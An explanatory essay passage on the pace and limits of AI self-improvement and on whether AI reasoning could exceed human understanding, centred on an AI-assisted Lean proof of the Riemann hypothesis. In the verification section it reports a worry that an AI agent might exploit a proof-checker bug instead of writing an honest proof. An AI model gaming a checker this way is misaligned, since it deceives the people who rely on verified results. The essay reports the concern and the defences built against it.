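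METR's result gives some reason to think that the bottleneck is not yet severe. If AI labour made algorithms improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast without help from extra hardware, the second formula's limit of 2 must be too low. But this holds only if METR is right to attribute the speedup to AI labour. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but that does not fully rule out an increase in compute for experiments. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

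Other bottlenecks may appear later. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* mentions data from real-world experiments, and constraints that nobody has noticed because they don't yet limit progress. Work that agents can't do could also become a bottleneck. By Amdahl's law, if 10% of the work stayed at human speed, research could go at most ten times as fast. Researchers would then spend all their time on the unautomated work, so further gains would depend on automating the tasks that had proved hardest.

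### What AI researchers expect

In several surveys, AI researchers have estimated how soon AI might go from human-level to far better than human. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018), Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers to suppose that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all tasks within two years of that point. A quarter of respondents gave 1% or less, and another quarter gave 25% or more. In the 2022 AI Impacts survey, the median respondent gave a 60% chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions within 30 years of reaching human level.

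Most of these researchers therefore thought the step was more likely to take years or decades than months. They were also counting from a machine that outperforms every worker, which is a much higher starting point than AGI as Genewein and colleagues define it, at the level of the median person. The expected time would be longer if counted from AGI.

Researchers were more receptive to the feedback argument when asked about it directly in the surveys. In the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents, some were asked about the claim that automated research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. A majority of this group gave the claim at least an even chance of being broadly right.

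These answers are weak evidence. Expertise in building AI doesn't make someone good at forecasting it, and small changes in wording shifted the answers by decades. In the 2023 survey, the median date for machines that could do every task better than people was 2047, while the median date for the full automation of all occupations was 2116. The surveys also came before AI agents did much of the leading companies' research, so the respondents were judging a feedback loop that none of them had seen.

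## Limits set by physics, mathematics and experiment

However good AI becomes at improving itself, it will face limits that apply to any mind. Thinking itself is limited because computation needs energy and no procedure can answer certain questions. Other limits restrict what thinking can achieve. A machine might understand the atmosphere better than any meteorologist and still be unable to predict whether it will rain in London in two months. Even if it designed a cancer drug in an afternoon, it would have to wait to see whether patients got better.

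In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh suggests that machine intelligence may run into such limits. Walsh sees no reason to think that human intelligence is either close to these limits or far below them. One of Walsh's examples is Dunbar's number, the 100 to 250 stable relationships that a person can maintain. But that limit seems to depend on brain size, which a machine's designers could change.

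### Energy, heat and the speed of light

Erasing information takes energy. Landauer's principle gives the smallest amount that can erase one bit:

$$E = k\,T\ln 2$$

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and *T* is the temperature in kelvin. At a room temperature of 300 kelvin, *E* is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) estimates that a modern computer uses about 10⁻¹⁷ joules to flip one switch, roughly 3,500 times *E*. If chips became 1.5 times as energy-efficient every year, they would reach the limit in about 20 years.

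At Landauer's limit, the brain's 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, would pay for

$$\frac{20}{2.9\times10^{-21}} \approx 7\times10^{21}$$

erased bits a second. One arithmetic operation erases several bits. By the more realistic of two estimates in *Scenarios and branch points*, an operation on numbers with *N* bits of precision erases about *N* log *N* bits, which is about 33 bits for 10-bit numbers. A perfect 20-watt computer could therefore do about 2 × 10²⁰ such operations a second.

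Published estimates of the brain's computation are far lower. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) considered four estimation methods, one of which uses Landauer's principle. In a summary for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ operations a second are more likely than not enough to match the brain's abilities. The higher figure in the table comes from the paper that compared the brain with the Frontier supercomputer.

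| Estimate for the brain | Perfect 20-watt computer | Perfect one-gigawatt data centre |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ operations a second | 200,000 times as many | 10 trillion times as many |
| 10¹⁷ operations a second | 2,000 times as many | 100 billion times as many |

Nobody knows how to build a computer that comes close to Landauer's limit, and extra computation helps only a machine that can use it well. But heat is no reason to expect reasoning to stop improving near the human level. Landauer's limit also does not apply to computation that never loses information, such as quantum computing that leaves the quantum state intact.

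Other physical limits are even further off. *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone from the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* (2023) describes Bremermann's limit, the maximum speed of computation in any isolated physical system, and the Bekenstein bound, the maximum amount of information that a region with a given amount of energy can hold. *Ultimate Intelligence Part II* (2015) cites a calculation by the physicist Seth Lloyd that a kilogram of matter, turned entirely into energy, could perform about 10⁵¹ operations a second on 10³¹ bits.

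The speed of light would matter much sooner. A signal needs at least 0.13 seconds to go round the Earth, and a processor running at 2 billion cycles a second completes about 270 million cycles in that time. A mind the size of the planet would have to do most of its thinking locally and share only the results.

### Questions that no program can settle

Some questions have no general method of solution, however much computing power is available. The best-known is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this correctly in every case:

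1. Suppose there were such a program, H.
2. Someone could then write a program D that runs H to find out what D itself will do, and then does the opposite. If H's answer is that D stops, D runs forever. If H's answer is that D runs forever, D stops.
3. H is therefore wrong about D, which contradicts the assumption that H is always right.

In an earlier, related result, Kurt Gödel proved that if a program can list a consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic, some true statements cannot be proved from those axioms.

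These theorems would limit a superintelligence, but they give people no advantage over it, and they don't rule out solving most individual cases. For example, a program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem will never stop. Mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove this, and a better mind might have done it much sooner.

### Hard problems and good approximations

Other problems have a method that always works but takes far too long. A salesman could find the shortest round trip through 82 cities by checking every route, but there are about 3 × 10¹²⁰ of them. Lloyd also estimates that the universe may have performed no more than 10¹²⁰ operations so far.

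Finding the shortest route through a set of points is NP-hard. This means that a fast method for solving every case would also give a fast method for every problem whose answers are quick to check, including many that people have failed to solve for decades. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, though nobody has proved it. Yet in 2006, mathematicians proved which route through 85,900 points on a computer chip was the shortest, using software that ruled out enormous groups of routes at once instead of checking each one.

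Results about computational hardness usually describe the worst case as the size of a problem grows without limit. The cases people care about may be much easier, and a nearly optimal answer may be good enough. Genewein and colleagues point out that approximate solutions often do well with far less computation than the worst case requires.

Chess shows how little a worst-case result can reveal. Perfect play on a board of *n* by *n* squares provably takes computing time that grows exponentially with *n*, but this tells us almost nothing about the ordinary board. The best program of 2020 had a rating 676 points above the human record, which gives it an expected score of about 98% against the strongest player in history. It does not play perfectly, but it plays much closer to perfectly than people do. Nobody could have worked out from the theorem that it was possible to play so much better than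 grandmasters.

In some tasks, no further improvement is possible. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) gives the example of checkers, for which computers have worked out perfect play. No opponent, however intelligent, can beat a program that uses it.

### The best possible learner

Mathematics also supplies an upper limit on learning. AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure, works roughly like this:

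1. It considers every program that could be producing its observations and rewards.
2. It gives each program a starting weight that halves with every extra bit of length, as in their formula.
3. After each observation, it lowers the weight of programs that made the observation unlikely and drops those that made it impossible.
4. It works out how much reward every possible plan would earn under each remaining program, and averages the results by weight.
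5. It takes the first action of the best plan, observes what happens and returns to step 3.

AIXI needs no separate rule for when to explore. Genewein and colleagues explain that an experiment with a poor immediate reward is still the best plan if the knowledge it brings leads to enough reward later.

Such a learner needs little evidence, as a simple case shows. Suppose it has to predict a series of yes-or-no events that follow a fixed rule, and the shortest program for that rule is 1,000 bits long. The learner always picks the answer predicted by the programs with more total weight, so every mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight starts at no more than 1, and the true program's weight stays at 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so the learner can make at most 1,000 mistakes, however long the series is.

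Nobody can build AIXI, because it would have to run every possible program, and Turing proved that no general method can tell which programs will ever produce an answer. Programs can approximate AIXI and improve with more computing power, but brute-force versions need rapidly growing resources for each small gain.

AIXI sets a limit on how well any agent can do on average across all computable environments, and on how few observations an agent can learn from. A specialised system may still do better than AIXI in particular environments, as a chess program would at chess. The theory also assumes that a computer could simulate the world, which the physicist Roger Penrose doubts.

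The limit is only a loose guide to real machines. Genewein and colleagues suggest that pretraining a large model to predict text is a rough, practical version of AIXI's method of prediction, but they say the arguments that this could lead to superintelligence are neither complete nor conclusive. The limit does rule out a mind that could deduce everything about the world from almost no evidence, because even AIXI has to gather more evidence when several simple explanations fit what it has seen.

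### Forecasts in a chaotic world

In a chaotic system, small errors in measuring the present grow exponentially. If errors double every *d* days, a forecast stays useful for

$$t = d\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{e_{\max}}{e_0}\right)$$

days, where *e*₀ is the error at the start and *e*max is the largest error anyone can tolerate. Suppose errors double every two days, the first measurement is off by 0.1 degrees, and the forecast becomes useless at 3.2 degrees. The error reaches that level after five doublings, or ten days.

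Instruments a thousand times as accurate would allow about ten more doublings of the error, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, and so extend the forecast by about 20 days. A millionfold improvement would extend it by about 40 days, and a forecast for a year would need measurements about 10⁵³ times as accurate. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei therefore expects even very powerful AI to predict such systems only slightly further ahead than people with computers do now.

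Real weather is harder still, because the doubling time isn't constant. Errors about a single cloud grow much faster than errors about a storm hundreds of kilometres across, and they soon spread to the storm. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz pointed out in 1969 that more detailed measurements may then gain less and less time. Suppose errors take four days to spread to a storm from features half its size, and each further halving of size takes only 0.63 times as long. The total is

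$$4 + 2.5 + 1.6 + 1.0 + \dots \approx 11 \text{ days}$$

and no amount of extra detail would push it higher. These numbers are only an illustration, but if the atmosphere behaves like this, there is a date beyond which no mind could forecast a particular storm. Someone would also have to measure the air everywhere at once, including over the oceans, and thinking harder is no substitute for that.

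Many useful predictions remain possible in chaotic systems. People can predict that July in Paris will be warmer than January, even though they cannot forecast the temperature on a given day next year. They can also act without a forecast, for example by building flood defences without knowing when the next flood will come.

### Experiments that take their own time

Questions that existing evidence doesn't settle require new evidence, and the processes being studied limit how quickly it can be collected. Amodei, who trained as a biologist, writes that growing cells can take days or weeks, animal experiments take months, and studies of people often take years. Thinking faster doesn't shorten any of these. Many experiments also depend on the results of earlier ones, so a laboratory can't run them all at once.

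An accurate simulation would avoid the wait for an experiment. AI systems can already replace some experiments with computation, as AlphaFold does for the shapes of proteins. But a simulation's accuracy depends on the knowledge that goes into it, and much of that knowledge is missing for a whole organism, an economy or a society. Genewein and colleagues doubt that anyone can simulate such systems precisely enough over long periods. In particle physics, the problem is instead that physicists have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them. A superintelligence might mostly help there by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

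Better ideas would shorten some delays. Clinical trials are slow partly because of bureaucracy, but Amodei thinks a lot of the delay comes from testing drugs that barely work. Suppose half of all patients recover without treatment. A trial needs about 1,600 patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drug that raises this to 55%, but only about 20 per group if the drug raises it to 90%. Regulators also move faster when the benefit is obvious. They approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been possible.

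Research on slow outcomes is harder to speed up. The direct way to find out whether a treatment lets people live to 150 is to wait. Amodei hopes for a measurable sign of ageing that would change within months, but researchers would first have to show that it predicts how long people live.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objects that nobody can be confident there are no ways to speed up or get around most of these bottlenecks. This is fair for any one of them, and Amodei agrees that intelligence will find ways around many over time. But it is less convincing for all of them together, because a single necessary experiment that nobody can shorten is enough to delay a whole project.

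### How much more intelligence would achieve

Amodei expects that powerful AI would let biology make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. Amodei's scenario involves millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel prize winner in most relevant fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. To estimate what these copies could do, Amodei considers the "marginal returns to intelligence", which is how much a task gains from extra intelligence when everything else stays the same.

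Amodei thinks the returns to intelligence are high in biology. About one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, may drive more than half of the field's progress. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could also have come sooner. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

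CRISPR is good evidence that people overlook valuable ideas, though it was harder to find than it looks in hindsight, because in the 1980s it was one of many puzzling stretches of DNA. The tenfold figure also assumes that waiting won't take up much of the time. If experiments that can't be shortened take up 30% of the time a line of research now needs, then by Amdahl's law even instant thinking would make the research only about three times as fast. To speed it up further, AI would have to need fewer experiments or run more of them in parallel. Amodei thinks both are possible, but is very sceptical that a century of progress could fit into one year.

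Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect less from extra intelligence. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that power, the ability to change one's environment, is what matters, and that people's power comes from technology rather than better brains. They think chess is a misleading guide to superintelligence because it rewards fast calculation, which most real tasks don't need. They argue that in many other tasks, skilled people are already close to the limit and the remaining errors come mostly from chance.

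They predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. These predictions are testable, and *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, argues that the evidence is turning against both.

Forecasting accuracy might have a ceiling, which can be illustrated with the Brier score. This is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, given everything anyone knows. A perfect forecaster says 70% and averages 0.21, and someone who says 60% does almost as well, averaging 0.22. But a better reasoner who found evidence that everyone else had missed, and could rightly say 95%, would average about 0.05. How much of the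 error is unavoidable therefore depends on how much evidence people are missing, which nobody knows in advance.

So far, AI has roughly matched expert human forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports on a contest between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals led by about 20 points a question in the second quarter of 2025, but by only 0.26 in summer 2026, which is well within the range of chance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) compares AI with superforecasters, people with exceptional records at prediction, and its results also look more like a tie than a win for AI. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the ForecastBench comparison uses human forecasts from 2024. The company sells superforecasters' services, but the objection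 is sound. It doesn't apply to Wilson's contest, where people and machines answered the same questions in the same season.

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted a tie, but an AI on its way past people would also draw level at some point. If forecasting scores stay level for several years while AI keeps getting better at other things, that will be strong evidence for a ceiling. People may have more room for improvement in other kinds of forecasting. *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* (Smelser, 2026) describes a study in which AI was better than people at predicting which new companies would succeed. In mathematics, where chance plays no part in whether a proof is right, the problems AI solved in 2026 are clear evidence that the best people were far from the limit.

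The evidence on persuasion is less favourable to their argument. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with nearly 19,000 conversations. AI was more persuasive than expert humans, including world championship debaters, even when the experts chose their own topics, did research beforehand, practised for hours and could win £1,000. It was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children.

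The prediction still stands, because it was about getting people to act against their own interests, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already pointed out that people often give to charity voluntarily. But skilled people no longer seem likely to be close to the limit of persuasion, at least in written conversation. After coaching, the experts could match the AI only when the researchers held it to human speed and message length, so its advantage seems to have come from supplying more information more quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor had named speed as an important human limitation, but thought it irrelevant in most areas.

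## Whether some reasoning lies beyond human understanding

Physics, logic and slow experiments limit every mind. People may also have limits on what they can understand, and a machine without those limits could have thoughts that nobody could follow, however patiently it explained them. Its reasoning would then differ from human reasoning in kind. If people have no such limits, a superintelligence would still discover far more than they could, but it could in principle teach them anything it discovered.

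### The case that people can understand anything

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that can be understood at all. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A universal computer, the kind of machine Alan Turing described, can run any program that any other computer can run. A phone and a supercomputer differ only in speed and memory.
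2. As far as anyone knows, the laws of physics let such a machine simulate any physical process, including whatever happens in a mind.
3. A person with pencil and paper can carry out the steps of any program, so people are universal too.
4. No mind can therefore do a kind of thinking that is closed to people. It can only be faster or have more memory, and people can add both by using computers.

Deutsch also thinks that believing in a realm beyond human explanation is like believing in magic. He argues that if such a realm affected the rest of the world, people could not properly explain the rest of the world either. This goes too far, because an explanation can be useful even if it has gaps. Doctors used aspirin successfully for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain.

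The main argument is better, but there is a gap between its third and fourth steps. Suppose someone who has never played chess works through AlphaZero's network by hand. If judging one position takes a billion multiplications, and each takes ten seconds, the job takes over 300 years. The person ends up with an excellent move but doesn't know why it is good. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point in 1980 about a person who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook.

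A common reply to Searle, that the understanding belongs to the whole system of person, paper and rules, doesn't help Deutsch even if it is right, because he needs the person to understand. He could say instead that understanding is itself a program, which people could run in their heads. But people can hold only four or five items in mind at once. They get around this by grouping, so that a chess master sees a castled king as one item instead of several pieces. The question is then whether every explanation divides into parts small enough for a person to grasp, and whether someone who has grasped all the parts can also grasp the whole.

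Some reasoning may be too long for people to follow, because some short mathematical statements have only extremely long proofs. Suppose every provable statement of *n* symbols had a proof within some computable limit, such as 2ⁿ symbols. A program could then find out whether a statement was provable by trying every proof up to that limit. Turing's work rules out such a program for any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic. So for any computable limit, some provable statement has only proofs that exceed it.

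Very long proofs are a problem for machines too, but a machine with a larger memory could take in more of them. Deutsch would say that people can enlarge their memories, perhaps one day by altering their brains. That may be true, but a chimpanzee with a sufficiently altered brain could also understand quantum physics. No one has proved that people are universal explainers with the brains they have now.

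### Minds with closed doors

The philosopher Colin McGinn takes the opposite view in "Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?" (1989). He calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if it can never form the concepts needed to understand that property. A monkey's mind, for example, is closed to electrons, even though electrons exist. McGinn thinks the human mind is closed to whatever links the brain to consciousness. In his view, people learn about experience through introspection and about brain cells by examining the brain, but neither method shows them both or gives them a concept that connects the two.

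Daniel Dennett, another philosopher, objected that monkeys can't understand questions about electrons either, whereas people do understand the question about consciousness. This is a real difference, but a question can be much easier to understand than its answer. A schoolchild can understand what Fermat's last theorem claims, but very few adults can follow the proof. A better objection to McGinn is that scientists often form concepts of things they can neither see nor feel. Physicists can't perceive quantum fields, but they arrived at the idea by looking for theories that explained their measurements.

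Chimpanzees are good evidence that some minds can't understand certain things, but not that human minds have such limits. No amount of teaching would get a chimpanzee to understand prime numbers, and it wouldn't notice that it was missing anything. People could be in that position relative to a superintelligence, but they can follow any explicit set of rules, which chimpanzees can't. If that ability is a threshold, as Deutsch believes, a chimpanzee's limits are a poor guide to ours.

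David Wolpert, who proved the no-free-lunch theorem with William Macready, goes further than McGinn in *What Can We Know About That Which We Cannot Even Imagine?* (2022). He points out that all human mathematics and science consists of finite strings of symbols, and asks whether this reflects the world or only the way people think. There may be questions that people can't pose, just as a single-celled paramecium can't pose the questions people ask. Perhaps mathematics seems to describe the world remarkably well because people notice only the parts of the world that their mathematics can describe.

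Nobody can give an example of what Wolpert has in mind, since an example would refute itself. His argument also applies to today's AI, because language models produce finite strings of symbols, and any proof that a computer can check is also a finite string. If Wolpert is right, these systems may share the human limit.

### What would count as evidence

No single case could settle the dispute, because Deutsch can always say that people who fail to understand something need more time, while McGinn and Wolpert can respond to a success by saying that the limit lies further out. A pattern across many cases would be more informative.

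It would be strong evidence against Deutsch's view if AI systems kept using an idea to solve new problems, but trained people with patient AI teachers still couldn't use it after decades. The AI systems' repeated success would suggest that there was something in the idea to understand. His view would gain support if results that at first baffled experts regularly ended up in textbooks, and if the time this took grew gradually with their difficulty.

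Someone has to test whether people understand the reasoning, not just whether they can repeat it. A person who understands a proof can tell which assumptions it needs, predict where it would fail if one of them changed, and adapt it to another problem.

### Checking, following and understanding

A simple fact about odd numbers helps distinguish three things that people often confuse. The first *n* odd numbers always add up to *n*². For example, 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16 = 4².

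- **Checking:** A trusted program reports that a proof of the rule is valid. Someone who reads the report knows that the rule is true and nothing else about it.
- **Following each step:** If the rule holds for the first *n* odd numbers, the next one is 2*n* + 1, and *n*² + 2*n* + 1 = (*n* + 1)². The rule therefore holds for the next case, and so on forever.
- **Understanding why:** Picture a square of *n* by *n* dots. Making it one dot wider and taller takes a new row of *n*, a new column of *n* and a corner dot, which is 2*n* + 1 dots, the next odd number. The same picture also shows how many dots enlarge a cube.

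In *After Math*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede (2026) draw a similar distinction between logical proofs, which a machine can check, and intelligible proofs, which give people ideas they can use. The two used to come together, because nobody could construct a very complicated logical proof without grasping some of its ideas. AI can now produce a logical proof without an intelligible one. De Toffoli and Duede conclude that OpenAI has given an answer to the Navier–Stokes problem but not a real solution. Whether that is right depends partly on what "solve" means, but the distinction is sound.

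Even a readable proof may not explain the one a computer checked. Torres (2026), in *No. 035*, describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that OpenAI's written Navier–Stokes proof does not correspond to the version in Lean, a proof-checking language.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The most extreme case so far is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found with Claude and released on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how evenly the prime numbers spread out. Let *P*(*x*) be the number of primes up to *x*, and Li(*x*) the standard estimate of that number, which is the area under the curve 1/ln *t* from 2 to *x*. The hypothesis implies that, for every *x* from 2,657 upwards,

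$$|P(x) - \mathrm{Li}(x)| < \frac{\sqrt{x}\,\ln x}{8\pi}$$

There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion. The estimate is off by about 38,000, and the hypothesis implies an error below 1.1 million. Mathematicians could already check such cases one at a time, but they couldn't prove that the error always stays within the hypothesis's limit. Alpöge's proof also covers the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet *L*-functions, which implies similar limits for other sets of primes, such as those that end in 7.

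Alpöge published about 17 million lines of Lean code but no paper. An AI-written version in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* reports that he considered this version unreadable "slop".

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct. Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.

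| Question | How people checked it |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the Riemann hypothesis? | Experts had already vetted the statement, which is part of Mathlib |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| Does it prove that exact statement? | Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's version |
| Is every step valid? | Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof |

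The number theorist Michael Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the results depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. An independent checker, nanoda, went through all 1,484,729 definitions and results they rely on and found no errors. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that nanoda checked the exported proof in less than half an hour.

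Several checkers were needed because any one of them might contain a bug. Joachim Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models got very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that some people worried an AI agent might exploit one instead of writing an honest proof. Breitner had not seen an agent do this unprompted, but he built a checker that has been formally proved never to accept a false result, and this checker accepted Alpöge's proof.

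So nobody has to trust Claude, or read the 17 million lines, to be confident that the hypothesis is true. The result is already useful. Kit Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, points out that mathematicians had proved hundreds of theorems that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". These all now hold without the "if", although hardly anyone understands why.

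### What mathematicians have understood so far

On the day of the announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao ranked three new AI-assisted proofs by how well people had "digested" them (*Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The first had a human-readable paper, the second had a rough paper with a broadly clear strategy, and the Riemann proof came last. One expert told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's outline seemed insane and added, "The only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization."

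The general shape of the argument soon became clearer. Mathematicians usually state the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, whose zeros control the errors in estimates of the primes. Each zero is a complex number, which has two parts, and the hypothesis is that the first part of every relevant zero is exactly 1/2. A zero with a first part of 0.6 would sometimes cause errors of around *x*^0.6, which is about 16 million when *x* is a trillion, compared with 1 million for √*x*. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the proof into three stages:

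1. The proof finds an upper limit, barely above √*x*, for certain weighted sums over the primes. The limit holds throughout long stretches of numbers, and there are such stretches as far out as anyone cares to look.
2. A zero with a first part greater than 1/2 would eventually push these sums over the limit, so there are no such zeros.
3. Zeros come in mirrored pairs, so a zero at 0.4 would need a partner at 0.6. There are therefore none below 1/2 either.

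Specialists understand the last two stages well. Nearly all the difficulty is in the first stage. Rubinstein, with help from three AI systems, has written a 265-page draft guide that tries to explain it in the style of classical number theory. The draft reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses but doesn't prove any of them outright. A reader can therefore see how the proof ends but still has to rely on the Lean code for the hardest part.

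Part of the central idea can also be described. In the 1960s, Sergei Stepanov found a new way to prove a simpler relative of the Riemann hypothesis, about the number of solutions to certain equations. He constructed a polynomial that was zero many times over at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if it is zero ten times over at each solution, there are at most 100 solutions. Repeated zeros show up in a function's derivatives, but whole numbers have no obvious derivative. According to Alpöge, Claude suggested a substitute, a chain of about √*x* operations called theta lifts, each taking the place of one repetition.

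Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne talk about the proof. Alpöge himself is still trying to absorb all the mathematics it uses.

### Length or ideas

Most of the proof's original length was unnecessary. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, published a version with about 76,000 lines. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, puts the reduction at 99.6%. Rubinstein reports that all six checkers in his test accepted the shorter proof. At ten seconds per line and eight hours a day, reading the original would take 16 years, and reading the new version would take less than a month.

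Nobody can learn the proof in a month that way. Sernau's group also published an edition meant to be readable, which has about 300,000 lines, four times as many as the compact one. Shortening a proof can remove what a reader needs, as when a textbook skips a step with the words "it is easy to see."

Conversely, a huge proof can be easy to understand. A week before Alpöge's announcement, theHigherGeometer described a Lean library of 240 million lines that confirms the Riemann hypothesis only for zeros up to a height of 10⁸. It took over 240,000 hours of processor time. No expert doubted the result or found it mysterious, because the library checks one range after another by known methods.

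So length is probably no longer the main obstacle. The remaining difficulty seems to be the ideas, especially the number of different fields they come from. Tao's first impression was that the proof uses the full power of the Langlands program, a vast network of links between number theory and other fields. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador compared it with four other proofs in Lean, three of them by people. The Riemann proof was spread most widely across fields, equivalent to an even split among 12, and 29% of the links between its steps joined different fields. These figures are rough, because Zador is not a mathematician and sorted the steps into fields automatically, partly by file name, but they fit what the specialists have reported.

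Zador compares Claude's approach to the brute-force search that Deep Blue used in chess. This comparison understates the human contribution, because Alpöge spent months guiding the work and supplied the simpler problem on which he and Claude modelled the proof. Zador also notes that mathematicians have so far found no new type of mathematics in the proof. If that remains true, different specialists already understand most of the proof's ingredients, but perhaps no single person knows them all.

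This supports Deutsch much more than McGinn. A reader who lacks five of the necessary fields is limited by time and memory, and Deutsch always allowed for those limits. Two weeks is also a very short time, given that experts needed about three years to agree that Grigori Perelman had proved the Poincaré conjecture, and Perelman wrote for people. Mathematicians have understood other AI results more quickly. Tao (2026) reports in *An experimental AI-math challenge* that by 19 October he had already posted a sketch of a proof that there are no Siegel zeros, a particular kind of possible exception to the generalised Riemann hypothesis.

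### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Chess offers a more direct test of whether people can learn ideas that a machine found by itself. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero, which learned chess without human games. They searched its internal activity for patterns that distinguished the plans it chose from the ones it rejected. They kept a pattern only if it seemed missing from human play and another neural network could learn it from example positions.

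Four top grandmasters then tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated these concepts. Next they studied AlphaZero's moves in those positions, with no explanation in words, and finally they tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four improved, by 6 to 42 percentage points. Some of AlphaZero's moves went against principles that strong players learn early, such as keeping the queen safe or not giving up material without a clear return.

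The result is encouraging but limited. Each round had only a dozen or so positions, so the smallest gain amounts to about one extra correct answer. There was no comparison group, and the players may have improved partly by getting used to AlphaZero's style. More importantly, the selection process discarded any concept that the other network couldn't learn. Schut and colleagues found that people can learn some superhuman knowledge, but their process probably discarded any concepts that people could never learn.

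Players can also find a better move without fully understanding it. A grandmaster may learn to recognise when a strange queen move works without being able to explain why. A harder test would be to have the players explain a concept to someone else, or predict which small change to a position would make the concept fail.

### Understanding as the aim

Many mathematicians think a correct answer that nobody understands doesn't achieve the purpose of mathematics. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration that Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major open problems, but argue that solving problems is only a tool and a stand-in for the real goal of understanding.

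*25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), an article in the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经 (Yicai), summarises the reasons behind a joint warning from 25 Fields medallists. Famous problems served as landmarks because solving one usually meant finding a new method or concept. Mathematicians then discussed and simplified the solution until students could learn it, which could take decades. The medallists fear that deciding ever faster whether statements are true or false could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop. Even when an AI has a good new idea, they think people have to develop it and connect it to the rest of mathematics before it becomes fruitful.

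Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replies in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that some human mathematics is already too big for one person. Many people worked for decades on the proof classifying the finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry, and it runs to thousands of pages. Understanding what an AI produces may likewise take "a village of mathematicians". This is a fair reply to anyone who requires one person to grasp the whole proof, but somebody understood each part of the classification when they wrote it, while parts of the Riemann proof may never have been clear to anyone.

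The declaration is about what mathematicians want, and the medallists do not argue that AI's ideas are beyond human reach. They complain partly that companies announce results before anyone has taken the time to extract the ideas. Developers have mostly trained models to find proofs that pass a checker, whether or not the proofs are clear. Some proofs may therefore be unreadable more because of how the models were trained than because of the limits of the human mind. If developers also rewarded models for proofs that people could learn from, and experts still made no progress with some of them, McGinn's view would become much more plausible.
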